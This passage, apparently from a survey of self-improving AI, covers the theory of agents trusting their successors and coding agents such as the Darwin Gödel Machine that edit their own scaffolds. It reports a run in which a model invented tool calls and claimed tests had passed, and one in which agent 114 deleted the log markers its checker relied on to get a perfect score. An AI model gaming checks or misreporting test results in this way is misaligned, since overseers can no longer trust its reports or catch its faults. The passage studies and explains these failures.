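Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting works too. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total reward is then at most 10, and everything after the first 100 steps adds less than 0.0003. A finite calculation can therefore refute the claim that one plan is at least as good as another whenever that claim is false. This lets an agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites, though it still has to prove some basic facts about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014)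 shows that this is possible in worlds whose causes and effects have a certain structure.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe another approach in which every agent uses the same theory. The theory includes a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a limited form of self-trust: if the theory proves a claim about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the claim is true of κ − 1. Suppose the successor acts only if it can prove the reservoir will be safe for the next κ steps. The parent can conclude that the reservoir will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Each approval therefore loses one step of trust, but if the parent hands over after one safe step, the total is still κ steps, which meets the parent's own standard.

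With this method, the agent can show that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, but its limited self-trust doesn't let it conclude that nothing ever will. People looking at the theory from outside can see that κ could be any number.

### Trust based on probabilities

A reasoner that is never quite certain about itself may be able to avoid Löb's theorem. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász explored this idea in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They wanted a system that assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about its own probabilities. The difficulty is a sentence like this:

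L: The probability of L is below 0.5.

A system that knows its own probabilities exactly contradicts itself whatever probability it gives L. If the probability is below 0.5, then L is true and the system knows it, so the probability should be 1. If the probability is 0.5 or more, then L is false and the system knows that too, so the probability should be 0.

Christiano and colleagues required slightly less self-knowledge. For any statement φ and any two fractions a and b, their rule is:

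if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system can now give L a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies within any given interval around 0.5, such as 0.49 to 0.51, but it can't tell whether the probability is slightly below 0.5. They proved that a system can follow this rule for every statement without contradicting itself.

The proof doesn't provide a practical program, and Fallenstein later found that the system is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems are.

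Reflective oracles use a similar idea. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, so any fixed answer would be wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses these oracles in a theory of agents that learn about one another, explains that the oracle must answer such a question yes or no with equal probability. The program is then equally likely to output 1 or 0, so neither answer is wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist mathematically, but no ordinary program can do everything they do.

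Scott Garrabrant and colleagues came closer to a usable method in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it calculates. No efficient strategy for betting against these probabilities can win unlimited amounts while risking only a limited loss. *Logical Induction* shows that such a program can run on an ordinary computer, though far too slowly to be practical.

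They also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its later self. In simplified form, for a claim φ and a probability p:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

If the inductor supposes that it will give a claim a probability above 90% after another year of calculation, it should already give that claim a probability of about 90% or more. The full theorem uses a slightly blurred cutoff at p, which prevents trouble from sentences like L.

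The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it sets no limit on how long the inductor's trust takes to become reliable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also covers only trust in the beliefs of later stages of the same program. It does not extend to trust in their decisions or in a successor with a new design.

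*Understanding Trust* deals with decisions directly. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Here, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. The agents choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

The simplest agent in the paper plans its whole life at once. If the world responds only to the agent's outward behavior, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself, because it can already plan any behavior the modification would produce. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent leaves no decisions to a later self that it would need to trust.

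An agent that makes each decision as it comes up does have to trust its later self, and sometimes it shouldn't. Suppose the agent must press a button twice, choosing red or green each time. It knows which press it is making but doesn't remember any earlier one. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it should press red now. It would do better still if it could modify its other self to press green.

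Demski and colleagues assume that coordination failures like this don't happen. They then show that an agent that knows how it will make a later decision, but not what it will decide, has no reason to modify its later self. Their other assumptions are also strong. Each self-modification can change only one later choice and can't lead to more modifications. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't show that the agent could recognize and approve a better design.

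### Trust for a limited time

Another response is to give up permanent guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only that a successor be approximately trustworthy for a limited period. The system never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But trustworthiness can still decline steadily over a series of successors that each meet this requirement.

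*The Self-Improvement Problem* gives a simple example. A program has six tasks, and the approval test counts only those it finishes within a time limit. The original program solves all six correctly but too slowly to score. Each new version solves one more task quickly and fails one more altogether:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
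| Original | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Every rewrite passes because it increases the number of tasks solved within the limit, but after three rewrites the program solves only half as many tasks as it did at the start. No program in the example refers to itself or is designed to trick the test.

The paper recommends repeating the evaluation now and then with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. It remains an open question how quickly the damage could build up if the proposed rewrites adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

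## The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that edits its own source code and uses programming tests to find out which edits help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the Gödel machine's requirement that each change be proved beneficial, because hardly any practical change to an AI system has such a proof. For example, giving a coding agent more tools doesn't always help, because a testing tool that suits one setup can confuse the agent in another.

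The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold. The model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, decides what to do at each step. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model: its prompts, tools and the control flow that connects them. The DGM edits only the scaffold and leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged.

Two systems from 2024 had already edited their own scaffolds. Eric Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer was a program that used a language model to improve other programs, and then itself. It judged each new version of itself by the programs that version produced. Xunjian Yin and colleagues' Gödel Agent both solved tasks and rewrote itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it the first self-referential agent framework of this kind inspired by the Gödel machine.

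Zhang and colleagues thought both had a weakness, because skill at the tasks did not always help with self-modification. They therefore tested the DGM on programming, hoping that an agent that got better at the tests would also get better at editing itself.

### One cycle

The DGM keeps an archive of agents that later cycles can build on. At first the archive contains one simple agent. Each cycle then goes as follows:

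1. Choose a parent from the archive at random, favoring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. Give another language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. o1 proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code. The result is a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
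5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise discard it.

In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the fraction of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | w | Chance of selection |
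|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but the system has already tried four edits of it, so B is the most likely parent, though even C has some chance.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent. The success-story algorithm would undo a change that had not helped, whereas the DGM keeps the worse version in case its descendants turn out better. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors, from cycles 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents.

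The agent can change all the Python code in its scaffold, including the tools it uses to edit itself, but not the weights of the language models, the tests, the rules of the archive, the formula for choosing parents or the instructions to o1. Zhang and colleagues point out that the selection procedure is also code, so an agent could in principle edit it. They left it fixed because they expected finding a better one to take far more computing.

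### From 20% to 50%

The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of mostly single-file exercises in six programming languages.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. Each run lasted 80 cycles and created one new agent per cycle. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

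Zhang and colleagues also tried three simpler versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked solved 51.0% of the same tasks.

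The archive clearly matters, since the version without one made almost no progress. One bad edit could spoil everything that came after it.

The value of self-editing is harder to judge. When the starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not depend on the editor improving. The other 11 points are the main evidence that early edits improved later ones. The simpler version cost about $10,000, and the full run cost more than twice as much. Running the simpler version for longer might have closed some of the gap in scores, though Zhang and colleagues report that its progress tapered off quickly.

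Some of the gain also comes from picking the highest scorer among many agents and reporting that same score. Polyglot gives an idea of how much. On the tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The second gain is still large, but about two-thirds the size of the first. Luck in a single run is a smaller concern, at least on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

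The instructions to o1 included the official hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could in theory have leaked into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the edits and found no sign of this.

### What it changed about itself

Most of the edits were changes a programmer might make to an awkward tool. One let the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file. Another replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one piece of text for another, and fails if the text to be replaced is missing or appears more than once. The second change led to a burst of successful descendants.

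Other edits changed how the agent worked. One version checked whether its answer was empty or altered only test files. If so, it restored the original code and tried again, up to three attempts in all. Later versions produced several solutions, had a language model choose the best, and took earlier attempts into account when making new ones.

Many of these improvements also worked with other models and tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises did nearly as well in other languages as one that evolved on exercises in all the languages.

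The improvements in the agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. On Polyglot, it scored 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent, and 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but each Polyglot gain amounts to about three tasks out of 225. Much of what this agent had gained with o3-mini apparently helped little with a different model.

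### The version that disabled its own check

A separate experiment tested whether the DGM could fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the record of its work grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented log became part of the model's input, so the model later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

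Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, giving one point per task for not inventing tool calls and another for actually using tools throughout. To detect invented calls, they had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever it ran a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

The run lasted 150 cycles. Agent 96 made real progress, with an average score of 1.67. Its ancestors had improved how tool calls were logged, then tried fixes such as deleting invented calls from the model's output.

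Agent 114 reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the check could no longer detect them.

The researchers could not tell this from the score. They discovered it by reading the edit that had produced the perfect result, which they could do because the archive stores every change. They had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when the agent could see it. Hiding the code evidently didn't prevent gaming, because the markers were in a file the agent could edit.

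Like EURISKO's H59, agent 114 interfered with the records used for scoring and left the scoring method unchanged. It is unclear whether the language model made the edit to defeat the check, but selection would have favored it either way. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", and a programmer might describe harmless tidying the same way.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

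The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent with a high test score will also be good at producing better agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best result among its descendants. The correlation in the DGM was weak, at 0.29 on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its whole clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is simple:

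value of an agent = tests passed in its clade / tests taken in its clade

Suppose two agents have each taken 10 tests and produced two children, which have also taken 10 tests each:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 and 3 | 12/30 = 40% |
| B | 4 | 6 and 7 | 17/30 = 57% |

The DGM would favor A as the next parent, while the HGM would favor B, whose descendants are improving.

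To choose an agent, the HGM draws a random number for each one from the range of success rates that its test results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so the HGM sometimes picks it over one with a higher value. As the run nears its end, the ranges narrow and the system concentrates on its best lines.

The HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can abandon a weak agent after a few failures. The DGM may run dozens of tests on a new agent even if an older one looks more promising. The HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 100 tests, for example, it adds another agent if it has 15 or fewer.

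The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Both figures give more weight to agents with more tests. Without this weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, much closer to the DGM's 0.41.

Wang and colleagues then compared the HGM with the DGM and with SICA, a similar coding agent by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues that keeps building on its best version. Each system had the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests:

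| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM saves substantial time, but its lead in accuracy is only about two tasks on each benchmark, which could be luck. In a larger run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the HGM improved an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%, a higher score than any human-designed agent had achieved with that model.

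### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM could not rewrite its instructions to o1, which were about improving a coding agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent has access to the code, earlier results and the number of cycles left, and it chooses what to change.

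On Polyglot, this freedom made little difference. Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, a gain similar to the DGM's. The freedom helped in two jobs where skill at the task has little to do with skill at editing code: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practiced by teaching the robot to walk and were finally tested on making it raise its body as high as possible.

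| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with instructions that people rewrote for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents that can't edit the meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

These scores are medians of five runs, except for the starting agent's. Hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM, but their lead over the DGM with rewritten instructions is not statistically significant. The zeros for paper decisions are misleading. The starting agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5.

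Zhang and colleagues next measured skill at improvement directly. They took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 cycles to produce a program that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best programs reached a median score of 0.630. The original meta agent made no progress, and neither did agents from the DGM with rewritten instructions.

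Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. It reached 0.620 with a fresh task agent, while the original meta agent reached only 0.100 with an evolved task agent. This is better evidence of skill at self-improvement than a rising test score, because the meta agent had never worked on mathematics. Part of the gain here too came from fixing the answer format, since the first grading programs scored 0 because their answers were in the wrong format.

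The evolved meta agents had improved their own record-keeping. One wrote code to track scores across versions and show whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. According to these notes, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and version 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of them. The next edit used these notes to set stricter rules for rejection. Lenat had decided what EURISKO should record about its own performance, but these agents determined that themselves.

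In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tests or the method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept both fixed for stability and safety, though they also report early trials in which agents edited the method of choosing parents. Going further is difficult because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the more open-ended a system becomes, the harder it is to ensure it keeps improving and does not degenerate.

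### Later systems

In the DGM and the HGM, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison to inform edits. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, since a mistake that occurs in both probably comes from the scaffold. It can also look at how an agent from another branch handled the same task and adapt whatever that agent did better.

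They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and gave their system and the HGM the same budget of 200 tests and 24 edits:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The Polyglot result held on the full set of 225 tasks. The improvements also carried over to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the agent evolved on Polyglot scored 26.7%, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent. The HGM's agent fell to 13.3%.

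Small differences in these experiments mean little, however, because Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeat runs. When they removed the comparisons between branches, their system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the HGM's 77.9%, even though it still had one kind of comparison that the HGM lacked.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes another recent system, Dream-RSI, which improves its exploration strategy by replaying the history of earlier discoveries and leaves the coding agent unchanged. The DGM did roughly the reverse, changing the agent and leaving the search strategy fixed.

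*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of hyperagents to optimization algorithms, which search for the best solution to a numerical problem. A task agent rewrites a project that trains a neural network to control such an algorithm, and a hyper agent edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. After 100 cycles, the resulting algorithms beat the best human-designed ones on three types of problem. The system rewrites the code that sets the neural network's weights, but it does not change the weights of the language model that does the rewriting.

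Language models can also learn from their own output or experience. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) treats this as a separate route to self-improvement. Changes to a scaffold are usually quicker and easier to reverse, while changes to the weights are slower but consolidate what the system has learned. Zhang and colleagues envisioned a DGM that would rewrite its own training code to produce a new model, but left this for future work because of the cost.

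### How much comes from the model

The language model proposes and writes these agents' edits, then does the tasks used to test them. A better model can therefore raise the scores without any self-modification.

The HGM's results allow a rough comparison between the gains from self-modification and those from a better model. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the system had not used during its search, the starting agent with GPT-5 mini solved 34.8%, and the evolved agent with the same model solved 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points. Replacing GPT-5 mini with the larger GPT-5 in the evolved agent added another 8.7 points, raising the score to 48.8%.

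Agents built on newer models have also surpassed the DGM's original result. In 2025 the DGM's best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks. A year later, Liu and colleagues' starting agent solved 68.3% of a similar set before making any edits.

A good model still needs a suitable scaffold. With the DGM's starting scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps because both had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The evolved scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the starting scaffold and 75.0% with one evolved using Qwen. So the benefit of a scaffold depends on the model, and may be far greater for one model than for another.

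### Is it a Gödel machine?

Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the DGM can change the program that makes the changes. But it lacks the guarantee that comes with a proof, and it can't replace its own evaluator. Because it keeps a population of programs and selects among them by results, it is closer to the evolutionary systems in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis.

Giving up proofs avoids the Löbian obstacle, because a separate procedure tests each successor and no agent has to show that its successor will reason soundly. But the tests cover only a sample of what an agent might do, and agent 114 passed its tests perfectly without fixing the fault.

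For the HGM, Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, define an agent's true clade value as the expected score of the best agent that will eventually descend from it. They prove that a system that knew this value could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that the system can repeat its tests under the same conditions, that each edit uses one unit of the budget, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. The theorem therefore leaves out two of the original machine's main difficulties, which are that it runs only once and that its proofs take time. The HGM also can only estimate the true value from the descendants it has produced so far. The theorem explains why it is sensible to measure descendants, but it doesn't give the HGM the Gödel machine's guarantee.

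### Do the gains compound?

If self-improvement compounded, better agents would make better edits, and progress would speed up or at least last longer than with a fixed editor. The DGM's progress did last longer, and its agents became more reliable editors, but neither result shows that progress sped up. Of the agents the DGM created, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

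Zhang and colleagues tested for compounding more directly with hyperagents. They ran two groups on mathematics grading for 200 cycles and let the meta agents edit themselves. One group started from scratch, and the other with what it had learned from earlier tasks involving papers and robots. The experienced group reached a median score of 0.640 and the other 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant.

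The experience had given the agents a faster start, but little of the advantage remained by the end. Frozen meta agents with the same experience had already reached 0.630 after 50 cycles, so another 150 cycles and the freedom to edit themselves seem to have added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains become harder as scores rise, and say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

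Current benchmarks may be unable to settle the question. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solves 96.9% of the tasks, so its score has almost no room to rise. The runs are also short, each producing at most a few hundred new agents. A better test would supply harder tasks as the agents improved and compare self-editing agents with a fixed editor that had the same model and budget.
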